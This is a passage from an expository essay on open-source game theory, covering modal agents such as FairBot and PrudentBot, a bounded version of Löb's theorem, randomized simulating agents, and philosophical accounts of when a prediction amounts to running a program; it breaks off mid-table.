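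The *fixed-point theorem* of provability logic removes the difficulty for modal agents. *A primer on provability logic* explains that provability logic, abbreviated GL after Gödel and Löb, is ordinary propositional logic with the added symbol □. Whatever GL proves about □ holds for provability in PA. If a definition has the form p ↔ φ(p) and every p on the right is inside a □, the theorem provides a formula without p that satisfies the definition. A companion result shows that any two solutions are provably equivalent. For FairBot against FairBot, where p is "the FairBots cooperate", the definition is p ↔ □p and the solution is "true". For FairBot against DefectBot, the solution is □⊥, which means that FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA were inconsistent.

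### Evaluating agents world by world

One can predict modal agents without writing any PA proofs. The method comes from the standard interpretation of GL, in which a formula can be true at some possible worlds and false at others. *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2023) gives a computer-checked proof that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold at every world of every suitable arrangement of worlds.

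A single chain of worlds, numbered upward from 0, is enough to predict two modal agents. □φ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every statement that begins with □ is true there, including □⊥. World 0 therefore represents a situation in which PA proves everything. From world 1 on, □⊥ is false.

PA proves that an agent cooperates if the agent cooperates at every world of the chain. PA+1 proves it if the agent cooperates at every world from world 1 onward, PA+2 if it does so from world 2 onward, and so on. The agent's actual action is the one the sequence settles on, because PA and all these extensions are consistent.

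When FairBot plays against FairBot, both cooperate at world 0, since everything counts as provable there. At world 1, each checks whether the other cooperated at world 0, which it did, so both cooperate again. The same happens at every later world.

Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at world 0 too, because even the false statement "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable there. At world 1 and all later worlds, the statement no longer counts as provable because it is false at a lower world, so FairBot defects.

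| Agent and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |

PrudentBot takes one world longer to defect against CooperateBot because its DefectBot check ignores world 0. CooperateBot can therefore first fail the check at world 1, which affects PrudentBot only from world 2. Barasz and colleagues found the same delay in terms of proofs, with PA+2 able to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

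A predictor can stop once no □-statement changes between one world and the next, because nothing will change after that. Every □-statement is true at world 0, and once it becomes false it stays false, because a lower world where the inner statement fails is also below all later worlds. A match whose formulas contain b different □-statements, counting those for the simpler agents, therefore settles by world b. Checking only whether the actions have stopped changing can give the wrong answer, since PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot at worlds 0 and 1 but later defects.

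The same method gives the outcome of FairBot against CupodBot. At world 0, FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. From world 1 on, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so FairBot exploits CupodBot. For the versions with a limit on proof length, the outcome was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* showed that it is the same for a particular proof system, by swapping C and D throughout the programs and their proofs.

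Because the evaluation is mechanical, two of the researchers behind the original paper wrote a program that checks the paper's results. In 2026 A. M. Berns published ModalAgents, a formalization of modal agents in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Like the original paper, it places no limit on proof length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, also from 2026, uses Lean for nine programs with such a limit.

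### What modal agents respond to

A predictor that reads source code could react to anything in it, including the programmer's name, but a modal agent reacts only to its opponent's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues call two agents *behaviourally equivalent* if PA proves that they take the same action against every opponent. Their Theorem 4.8 states that a modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. This holds because the agent's formula mentions only its opponent's actions, and PA proves each statement about one opponent's actions equivalent to the matching statement about the other's. CliqueBot cooperates with its copy but defects against the same program with an extra comment, so it is not a modal agent.

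The equivalence has to be provable, not merely true. Consider an agent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. It always defects, like DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this, since doing so would amount to proving that PA is consistent. CupodBot, a modal agent, therefore treats the two differently. It defects against DefectBot because there is a proof that DefectBot defects, and it cooperates with the other agent because there is no such proof.

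*JustBot* illustrates another limit of the theorem. It cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same test, so the two are behaviourally equivalent, and no modal agent can exploit JustBot. A non-modal program can exploit it by cooperating if the opponent's code is exactly FairBot's and defecting otherwise. JustBot would then cooperate while the program defects. FairBot would be safe because it tests how the opponent acts against FairBot itself.

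The theorem also explains why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts toward a third party, DefectBot. No agent of rank 0 can provably cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose an agent X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X too, and X's formula depends on nothing else, so X must also cooperate with CooperateBot. PrudentBot can distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot because it checks whether each one defects against DefectBot.

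### Why no agent is best against everyone

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the table above, but no agent does best against every opponent if opponents can be arbitrary programs. For any agent X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other agent.

Modal agents cannot single out an opponent by its code, but they can still punish behaviour. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. Their example is *TrollBot*, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot meets this condition and earns 2 against TrollBot. FairBot and PrudentBot sensibly defect against DefectBot, so each ends up in mutual defection with TrollBot and earns 1.

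A different obstacle is that some opponents' willingness to cooperate can be proved only in strong proof systems. For each number K, there is an agent *WaitFairBot* that cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot. On the chain, WaitFairBot defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K. At each later world, it cooperates as long as X has cooperated at every world from K to the previous one.

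Barasz and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. In the chain of worlds, X faces the same situation up to world K as it does against DefectBot, so if it has settled on defecting by then, it defects at world K. WaitFairBot requires cooperation at world K and so never cooperates with X. A FairBot that searched in PA+(K+1) instead of PA would succeed against this WaitFairBot but fail against one with a larger K. An agent could avoid the problem for every K only by cooperating with DefectBot.

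Barasz and colleagues suspect that PrudentBot is still good enough in practice. They expect most opponents either to ignore predictions or to use them for a sensible purpose, and they see no reason for a TrollBot to arise naturally. This seems reasonable, though it depends on who writes the programs. They leave open whether anyone can turn "good enough in practice" into a precise notion of optimality.

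Simulated populations offer some evidence about which programs do well. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* simulates random mixtures of eight programs, including a FairBot with limited proof length, in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every sampled population ended in full cooperation. This result assumes an answer to an unresolved question about proof length that affects two pairings, and under the opposite answer, 95.9% of the populations ended in full cooperation. In some populations only the limited FairBot survived, but in most it shared the population with CooperateBot and a third program. The eight programs include neither PrudentBot nor TrollBot. A PrudentBot that entered one of the mixed populations would earn 3 by defecting against each CooperateBot, so those mixtures would probably not last.

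## Bounded proof search compared with bounded simulation

*DupocBot(k)*, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", is FairBot with a limit on proof length. It cooperates if there is a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if k is large enough, even though the limit of k symbols seems to make this impossible. Each copy returns C only after finding a proof that the other returns C, and neither contains an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to reach the limit and fail. A proof of cooperation also seems to require showing that DupocBot proves that DupocBot proves, and so on without end, which would not fit in k symbols. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for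 cooperation, such as that both players would be better off.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but DupocBot needs one of at most k symbols. Critch therefore proved a version that keeps track of lengths. Let S be the proof system and p(k) the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". S can prove, for all k at once,

□_k p(k) → p(k),

because a proof of p(k) with at most k symbols is exactly what the copies search for. According to the *bounded Löb theorem*, there is then a threshold k̂ such that S proves p(k) for every k above it.

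The argument follows the unbounded one. It uses a sentence ψ(k) that S proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols, then p(k)". Here g is a length that grows with k, but much more slowly than k does. For large k:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols. S can verify this fact in a second proof, of length h.
2. p(k) follows from ψ(k) together with the fact that ψ(k) has such a proof. Joining the two proofs therefore gives a proof of p(k) with little more than g + h symbols.
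3. This total is below k, so the copies find a proof of p(k) and cooperate.
4. S has now shown that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols, then p(k). That is what ψ(k) amounts to, so S has proved ψ(k).
5. The argument so far covers every large k. To apply it to one particular k, S only has to write that number down, which takes about log₂ k symbols in binary. The proof of ψ(k) therefore has a fixed number of symbols plus a small multiple of log₂ k, and this is less than g.
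6. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g symbols, and p(k) follows.

The argument depends on h, the work needed to verify a proof inside the system. Critch expected h to be proportional to g in practical systems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves a weaker bound for one specific system, in which h is at most a polynomial in g of degree 16. This bound is enough because g only has to be somewhat larger than log k, and any fixed power of log k is far smaller than k when k is large.

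The two agents don't have to be copies or have the same limit. Critch showed that any two agents cooperate if each acts on a proof of the other's cooperation, both limits are high enough, and each agent searches further when its opponent's code is long. The agents need some extra allowance for long opponents because a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to name the opponent. If h is proportional to g, an allowance of 7ℓ² symbols for an opponent of ℓ symbols meets the condition in Critch's theorem. For an opponent of 100 symbols, that is 70,000 symbols.

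### The unknown threshold and a correction

Nobody has calculated k̂ for a specific system, and Levine lists this as an open problem. Any rough estimate depends heavily on how many symbols it takes to verify a proof. Suppose the general argument, applied to a particular k, takes about 20,000 symbols. If verifying a proof takes ten times as many symbols as the proof has, then g + h is about 220,000, and a k slightly above that is enough. If verifying a proof of n symbols takes n^16 symbols, the argument requires a k of about 10^69. The true threshold could be much lower than either figure, because the copies may have a shorter proof that uses a different argument. Levine suggests starting with an experiment that runs bounded searches in a weak proof system for two given agents and records the smallest k at which they cooperate.

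Levine reports that in 2026 the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof, and that Critch then changed the theorem's hypothesis. The general theorem allows any search limit f(k), not just k, provided that f(k) grows fast enough. The 2016 version requires only that f(k) does grow fast enough, but its proof relies on S being able to *prove* that it does. This was probably the gap, because Levine's open problem refers to establishing the "internal domination" that the theorem requires.

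A counterexample shows that it is not enough for the growth condition on f to be true. Let p(k) now be "no number below k codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose S is consistent. Then f(k) always equals k, which grows fast enough. S can also prove □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k), since either p(k) is true, or f(k) is 0 and no proof has 0 symbols. The 2016 theorem would then imply that S proves that p(k) holds for all large k. S would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

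DupocBot avoids this problem because its limit is k, and S can prove that k outgrows any power of log k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* also includes a computer-checked proof that two copies of DupocBot cooperate for all sufficiently large k.

### The search is far larger than the proof

Above the threshold, the length of the proof that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy grows only with log k. Even k = 10^100 has just 333 binary digits. But the time for a failed search is exponential in k. With an alphabet of only two symbols, a search with k = 1,000 that finds nothing has to check more than 10^301 texts of 1,000 symbols, as well as all the shorter ones.

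A successful search can stop early, but it still does far more work than the proof records. If the shortest proof has 300 symbols and the search checks texts in order of length, it first checks about 2 × 10^90 shorter texts. A trace of the search would include all of them, so a 300-symbol proof can't be that trace. This matters for whether a proof contains a run of the agent. The proof shows that a suitable text exists, which is enough to determine the result of the search without checking the earlier texts.

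### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot(k) is CupodBot with the same limit on proof length. Two CupodBots defect against each other, while two DupocBots cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that many readers expect CupodBot to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DupocBot, because it never exploits anyone. They conjectured that when the two programs play each other with large k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

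CupodBot is DupocBot with C and D exchanged, but Critch, Dennis and Russell found that this symmetry is not enough to prove the result, because C and D keep their places inside the proof checker that both programs use. If C were the number 0 and D the number 1, for example, a statement about D might need a slightly longer proof than the matching statement about C, and even one extra symbol can put a proof over the search's fixed length limit.

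*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* removes this difficulty by choosing a proof system that treats the actions alike. Its system S is PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. The argument then has four steps:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two constants throughout. PA's own axioms don't mention them, the extra axiom still holds with its alternatives swapped, and the rules of inference work for any constant. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence, with the same length.
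2. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Exchanging C and D turns one sentence into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. DupocBot would then have found a proof of a false statement, which is impossible because S is sound.
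4. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 2 requires a special way of naming programs. A sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by its code number, and an ordinary numeral doesn't change when C and D are swapped. The paper therefore names each program with an expression that contains the action constants and evaluates to the program's code number. Swapping the constants in this expression gives a name for the program with C and D swapped.

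The result holds for every k, even one too small to allow any proof, but it depends on the symmetry of S. In a system that assigns fixed numbers to C and D, soundness alone does not rule out mutual cooperation or mutual defection. DupocBot might find a proof that CupodBot's search fails, and both would cooperate. Or CupodBot might find a proof that DupocBot's search fails, and both would defect.

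The paper's Lean formalization has about 159,000 lines, of which 96,000 prove the bound on verifying proofs. Language models wrote most of it, but Lean checks every step. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library that the formalization uses needs to examine only ten definitions.

The formalization also corrects an example from Critch, Dennis and Russell. *DIMCID* defects if it finds a proof of the sentence "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects". When k is large, it defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot, which never defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. A proof of the sentence would make DIMCID defect, and the sentence would then be true because its "if" part would be false. So if the sentence has a short enough proof, it is true, and the bounded Löb theorem implies that it does have one when k is large. DupocBot also defects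 against DIMCID, a case they had left open, because no proof can show that DIMCID cooperates.

### Proving that a search fails

DupocBot cooperates with its copy because their proof searches succeed. Many other outcomes require a program to prove that a search *fails*. As we saw with the contrary agent, such a proof can take more than k symbols when the search has limit k.

CupodTrollBot, for example, searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. That proof must show that CupodTrollBot's own search, which also has limit k, fails. If such a proof exists, both agents cooperate; otherwise DupocBot exploits CupodTrollBot by defecting.

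Whether the proof fits depends on how many symbols S needs to prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols. Pudlák's bounds on this number are far apart, and whether about n symbols are enough is an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* has a table of twelve programs in which the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings are theorems and the other nine depend on this problem.

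PrudentBot has the same difficulty. The paper's version searches S for proofs of at most k symbols in both checks. DupocBot passes the DefectBot check only if S can prove within k symbols that DupocBot's search fails against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies if S has such a proof, and defects against both otherwise.

The original PrudentBot used PA+1 for this check, but according to the paper, when proof length is limited there is no stronger system available, only a larger limit. This seems too pessimistic, because the DefectBot check could look for proofs of at most k symbols in S plus the axiom that S is consistent. That system has a short proof that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, by the same reasoning as for FairBot. With this change, PrudentBot should cooperate with DupocBot and with its own copies once k is large, though that claim still needs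 a full proof.

### Simulating the opponent with a small chance of stopping

A program can also predict its opponent by running it, if something prevents an endless regress. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes the *ε-grounded FairBot*, which he first proposed in 2019:

```
with probability ε: return C
otherwise: run the opponent against this program and return its action
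```

When two copies meet, each usually simulates the other, and the simulated program usually starts its own simulation. Eventually one of the nested programs cooperates without running a simulation. Each program further out copies this action in turn, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

Let m be the mean number of nested simulations that one player starts. The player starts one simulation with probability 1 − ε, and that simulation leads to m more on average, so m = (1 − ε)(1 + m), which gives m = (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 0.05, the mean is 19, and the chance of reaching 100 or more simulations is about 0.6%.

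A smaller ε means more simulation, while a larger one gives away more to opponents that defect. Suppose an opponent cooperates with grounded FairBot with probability p. Grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In Critch's payoff table, a player gains 2 if the other cooperates and gives up 1 by cooperating, so the opponent earns on average

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff is highest at p = 1, where it is 2. Two grounded FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium whenever 0 < ε ≤ 1/2. (Oesterheld's limit is 2/3 because he uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator.) With ε = 0.05, grounded FairBot earns 0.95 on average against DefectBot, which earns 1.1, whereas DupocBot never loses anything in this way.

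A counter could not replace the random choice. Suppose a program with its counter at n simulates the opponent against a version with the counter at n − 1, and the version at 0 cooperates. An opponent could read the counter, cooperate with version n − 1 and defect against version n. Version n would then cooperate and earn nothing. Grounded FairBot avoids this because the simulated opponent receives exactly the same code as the real one.

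### When a prover meets a simulator

Oesterheld asked whether programs that use proofs cooperate with programs that use simulation. DupocBot, which uses proofs, and grounded FairBot, which uses simulation, do cooperate. Let G be the statement that grounded FairBot cooperates with DupocBot. If G has a proof, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, grounded FairBot does too, whether it cooperates outright or copies the action it sees in its simulation. So if G is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem G is provable. DupocBot finds the proof, and both programs cooperate.

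The proof in PA has to account for random choices here, but only in a simple way. Oesterheld treats a random program as a deterministic one that also reads an infinite string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for example, grounded FairBot cooperates outright when the first three bits are 0. The proof shows that grounded FairBot cooperates both when the string begins with 000 and when it doesn't.

*CIMCIC*, a program from Critch, Dennis and Russell, cooperates if it proves "if CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent cooperates". That statement follows directly from Grounded FairBot's code, so the two cooperate, and the proof doesn't require Löb's theorem.

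PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with grounded FairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and so fails a check for certain defection. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot checks only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, grounded FairBot passes and both programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

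Under these conditions on ε and θ, any two of the four programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. None of the four cooperates with CliqueBot.

For simplicity, Oesterheld lets the proof searches run without a limit. Limits should not change the result for DupocBot, since S can prove that if G has a proof of at most k symbols, then G is true, which is what the bounded Löb theorem requires. But with limits, the search's running time matters again. If ε is 0.05, grounded FairBot runs DupocBot's entire search in 95% of games, so the pairing takes far longer than a match between two grounded FairBots.

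### Cost, robustness and randomness

The table compares DupocBot(k) with grounded FairBot at ε = 0.05.

| Opponent | DupocBot(k) | Grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | Cooperates if k is above an unknown threshold | Cooperates after 19 nested simulations on average |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects with probability 0.95 |
| Runs a simple loop for most of the time allowed, then cooperates | Cooperates if a short proof covers the loop | May run out of time |
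| Makes a million-step calculation with no shortcut, then cooperates | Defects unless k leaves room for a very long proof | Cooperates |
| Cooperates with probability 0.5 | Defects | Cooperates with probability 0.525 |

Simulation takes far less computation than proof search when the opponent is a copy of the agent. Even if the shortest proof had only 300 symbols, no computer could check all the texts that come before it in the search. Players could reduce the computation by submitting proofs along with their programs, since checking a proof is quick, but someone would have to find the proofs in advance.

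Simulation takes at least as long as the opponent does. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* names long running times as a weakness of grounded FairBot, though its writer still finds simulation more intuitive than proving things about arbitrary programs. A prover can be faster against a slow opponent if a simple invariant is enough to prove the result, as it is for the Counter. Simulation has the advantage when the calculation has no shortcut, because the proof may have to repeat the whole run.

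The two programs also differ in how they treat opponents that behave alike. Grounded FairBot responds only to what the opponent does in the simulation, so two opponents that act identically get the same response if there is time to run them. DupocBot may cooperate with one and defect against the other if only one has a short enough proof of cooperation. Levine mentions that supporters of simulation consider it more robust and less "mind-bending" than the Löbian approach. They seem right about robustness here, although DupocBot is safer against an opponent that defects.

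Grounded FairBot is simple, but it depends on random numbers, which becomes an obstacle in larger games. Tennenholtz's *folk theorem* describes the payoffs that players can reach in program equilibrium, and its proof uses programs that compare code as CliqueBot does. Oesterheld notes that none of the more robust approaches he discusses is enough to prove the theorem for games with an arbitrary number of players.

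With as few as three players, simulation may never end. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, and if ε is below 1/2, this is more than one and the process can continue forever. The probability h that it ends satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h², because both simulations have to finish. For ε = 0.05, h is only 1/19. If all runs at the same depth shared one random choice, they would stop together and the process would end with probability 1, but the players would need a common source of random numbers, which the two-player version doesn't require. Levine reports that a 2025 paper by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer characterizes the equilibria that simulation-based programs achieve.

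## Whether a proof contains a run of the agent

DupocBot's search for a proof is a long computation that might contain a run of the opponent. To settle whether it does, we need to know what makes a physical process a run of one program rather than another. Philosophers of mind discuss this question, which they call *implementation*, because many of them believe that anything that runs the right program has a mind.

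### A rock that runs every program

Suppose a process runs a program if it passes through the program's states in the right order. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, in this sense, every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) works through the argument using a rock and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B.

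Let s₁ to s₇ be the rock's physical conditions in each successive minute from 12:00 to 12:07. These conditions all differ, because outside influences keep changing the rock in tiny ways. If we define a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works on Hoare's division program. If we label the rock's conditions in four successive minutes (7, 0), (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), the rock has divided 7 by 2.

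If this were enough, every predictor would contain a run of every agent, and so would an ordinary table. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, proposes a stricter condition. There must be a mapping from the system's physical states to the program's states that preserves *every* transition in the program. If the program goes from state S to state S′ on input I, then being in any physical state that maps to S and receiving an input that maps to I must *reliably cause* the system to enter a state that maps to S′. Any outputs must match in the same way.

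The rock fails this test in two ways. First, a does not reliably lead to b, because if a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition with no label. Second, the division program has transitions that this run never uses, such as the one from (9, 0) to (7, 1), and nothing about the rock corresponds to them. As Chalmers puts it, Putnam has matched only a trace of the machine.

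The requirement about transitions that never happen is controversial. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Chalmers himself mentions a difficulty that Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. Suppose someone disables a part of a machine that the current run never uses. The run goes exactly as before, and Maudlin doubts that the change could remove a conscious experience. It also seems odd that disabling the unused part could stop the machine from running its program.

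Predictors could face a practical version of this. An emulator (a program that executes another program's code step by step) might save space by deleting every branch that the agent won't take on the given input. By Chalmers's condition, it then runs a smaller program that does the same things on this input, and no longer runs the agent. That seems acceptable. If only the states of the actual run mattered, we would need another way to rule out the rock's arbitrary labels.

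### States with parts

Chalmers found that the condition above is still too easy to meet if a program's states are single labels with no internal structure. He compares a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives with another that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. The second machine ignores its result, just as the chess-playing agent ignores the move it has found. If the simple machine also has a notebook that records all its inputs and a dial with enough settings, it is in a different state after every sequence of inputs. We can then label each of its states with the state the prime-tester would have reached. All the transitions match the prime-tester's, including those that never happen, so the simple machine counts as running the prime-tester.

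Chalmers's remedy describes a state as a list of values, like the contents of a computer's memory cells. Each value must belong to a separate region of the system, and the transitions must hold for every combination of values. A program with 1,000 such parts and ten possible values for each imposes at least 10^1000 constraints. A rock has no realistic chance of meeting them, even with a notebook.

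The remedy has problems that Chalmers leaves open. A system could still get around it by copying its entire state into each of its parts at every step. With three parts, the system would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps, so no real predictor will work this way. Requiring separate regions is also too strict for an ordinary computer with virtual memory, which moves a variable from place to place and tracks it with a pointer. Chalmers suggests saying that such a computer implements a more complicated program, which has a suitable mathematical relation to the original. We would have to say the same of a predictor that writes "n(1) = 2" on one line and "n(2) = 4" on the next, because the value of n keeps moving down the page.

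*A Theory of Computational Implementation* (Rescorla 2016) offers a rival account, in which a system implements a computational model if the model accurately describes it, meaning that the system reliably moves between computational states as the model's instructions specify. Like Chalmers's condition, this requirement applies to the steps between input and output.

Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, defends a looser view of computation. When scientists explain how a desert ant finds its nest, they say it computes the displacement from its current position to the nest. This specifies a mathematical function, and how the ant computes it is a further hypothesis. On Egan's view, a system computes a function if it reliably goes from the states that stand for the function's arguments to the state that stands for its value, for every argument and not just those that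 come up.

This is a reasonable account of computing a function, but it would be a poor account of running a program. The Counter returns "one box" whatever description it receives. A sign with "one box" painted on it shows the same answer for every description, but it doesn't run the Counter. Egan doesn't claim otherwise, since many programs can compute the same function.

### Is a perfect predictor an interpreter?

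An argument from online discussions of decision theory also relies on the idea that only input and output matter. An *interpreter* is a program that carries out the instructions in another program's source code. Suppose someone has a tool that reads programs in a certain language and works out what each *would* output if somebody ran it. By this argument, the tool is an interpreter, because working out what the sum of 2 and 2 would be is the same as working out the sum. Any "static analysis" that always gives the right output would also be an interpreter, so a predictor that is always right would have to have run the agent.

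Those who think an agent can be predicted without running it reply that a reader can learn a great deal about a program before the reasoning amounts to a run. If a program launches missiles and then returns 0, a reader can tell, without launching any missiles, that it will return 0 as long as the launch routine finishes. A reader can also prove that some programs never halt, which no run could establish. These examples are sound, but they show only that *some* predictions don't involve a run, and the argument was about a tool that is always right.

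The argument fails for such a tool as well, because it uses "interpreter" in two senses. An interpreter can mean anything that returns the right output for every program, or something that works by carrying out the program's instructions. Perfect accuracy makes the tool an interpreter only in the first sense. An unlimited search through PA proofs, for example, returns the right output for every program that halts, but it doesn't carry out the program's instructions. The time hierarchy theorem implies that a perfectly accurate tool cannot always be much faster than running the program, but the tool can be that slow without passing through the program's states.

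A practical tool would probably use an invariant for the Counter and execute the code step by step when it finds no shortcut. It would then run some agents and not others, so one has to check separately whether each prediction involved a run.

The way programmers talk somewhat supports the other side. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may detect that the Counter's loop always ends with n = 2 × 10^100 and replace the loop with that value. Programmers who executed the compiled program would still say they had run the Counter, though n never had the value 14. By Chalmers's condition, they ran a different program that gives the same answer. That seems right, but it makes his condition stricter than everyday usage, and anyone who prefers everyday usage will find it hard to say how an optimized run differs from a proof by invariant.

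A successful simulation can be written out as a proof of what the simulated program does, which is why *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes simulation and provability as two sides of the same coin. But a proof does not always contain a simulation. Nobody could recover the Counter's 10^100 states from its four-line proof without doing the additions.

### The Counter and the Comparer

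The Counter's proof by induction does not meet Chalmers's condition, which requires a physical state for n = 14 that reliably leads to a state for n = 16. The predictor has neither state. Line 2 of the proof shows that an even n is still even after another pass, which covers this transition and all the others, but the predictor can prove this general statement without undergoing any of them.

The Comparer is a harder case. Suppose the predictor writes the natural proof by calculating both expected payoffs from the estimate it finds in the Comparer's code. If the estimate were 0.4 instead of 0.99, the predictor would calculate $400,000 for one box and $601,000 for both, and would conclude "both boxes". The Comparer would do the same. The predictor therefore meets Chalmers's condition for implementing a program that calculates two payoffs, compares them and picks the action with the larger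 payoff, and that program is the Comparer if we ignore where the Comparer stores its figures.

The other proof compares the estimate with the threshold 0.5005 without calculating either figure, so a predictor that uses it doesn't run the Comparer in this sense. Whether a prediction by proof contains a run of the agent can therefore depend on the proof, even when the agent and the conclusion are the same.

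### Searching for a proof, holding it and checking it

So far the predictor has worked out its proof by calculation. DupocBot instead finds proofs by going through every possible text, which separates searching for a proof from holding it once found and from checking it.

The easiest case is a finished proof stored in a computer's memory, which runs nothing because it doesn't change and so has no transitions. Even a proof that lists every state of the agent doesn't run it, just as a printed record of a chess game is not a game in progress.

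The case of checking a proof is less simple. A checker given the trace-like proof for a Counter with three passes confirms each addition in the order the Counter would perform them. But if someone changes the second line to give n(2) as 5 instead of 4, the checker rejects the proof and stops, whereas a Counter whose n had become 5 would go on to 7. The checker therefore fails Chalmers's condition. Someone who *writes* the proof by calculating each line from the one before meets the condition, because they would carry on from 5 to 7.

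If only the states of the actual run matter, then the checker runs the Counter. DupocBot's blind search also checks trace-like proofs about programs that have nothing to do with its opponent. If checking such a proof amounts to running the program, then, strangely, a failed search with limit k runs every agent whose trace fits into a proof of k symbols. (A search could avoid this by looking at the last line first and discarding any text that ends in the wrong sentence.) By Chalmers's condition, the search runs none of these agents, even if the proof it eventually finds is a trace.

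The search can still be a run of the opponent when DupocBot(k) meets an exact copy of itself. Both programs search for a proof of the same sentence, check the same texts in the same order, stop at the same proof, and return C. Each copy's search is therefore a complete run of its opponent's search, even by Chalmers's condition, though neither copy was following its opponent's code.

Suppose the two bounded FairBots have different code but search in the same order. FB₁ looks for a proof that FB₂ cooperates with FB₁, and FB₂ looks for a proof that FB₁ cooperates with FB₂. They check the same texts by the same rules and differ only in which sentence the last line must contain. If FB₁ finds its proof at 300 symbols and FB₂ finds its own at 310, their searches match step for step until FB₁ stops. Strictly speaking, FB₁'s search is not a run of FB₂'s, because each would stop at a text that the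 other would pass over. But such texts are few compared with the enormous number that both searches treat the same way.

The searches are alike because the programs use the same method, and a searcher learns nothing about its opponent from the resemblance. A program that searches the same texts for a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes resembles FB₂ just as closely. DupocBot's search against DefectBot is also much like FB₂'s, though DefectBot doesn't search. A searcher learns about its opponent from the proof, which doesn't record the search.

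### Five predictors compared

The table applies three accounts to five predictors, each of which can take as input any description the agent might receive. The middle column assumes some rule against arbitrary labels. Without such a rule, every entry in that column would be "yes", for the same reason that applied to the rock.

| Predictor | Chalmers's condition | Only the states of the actual run matter | Only input and output matter |
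|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
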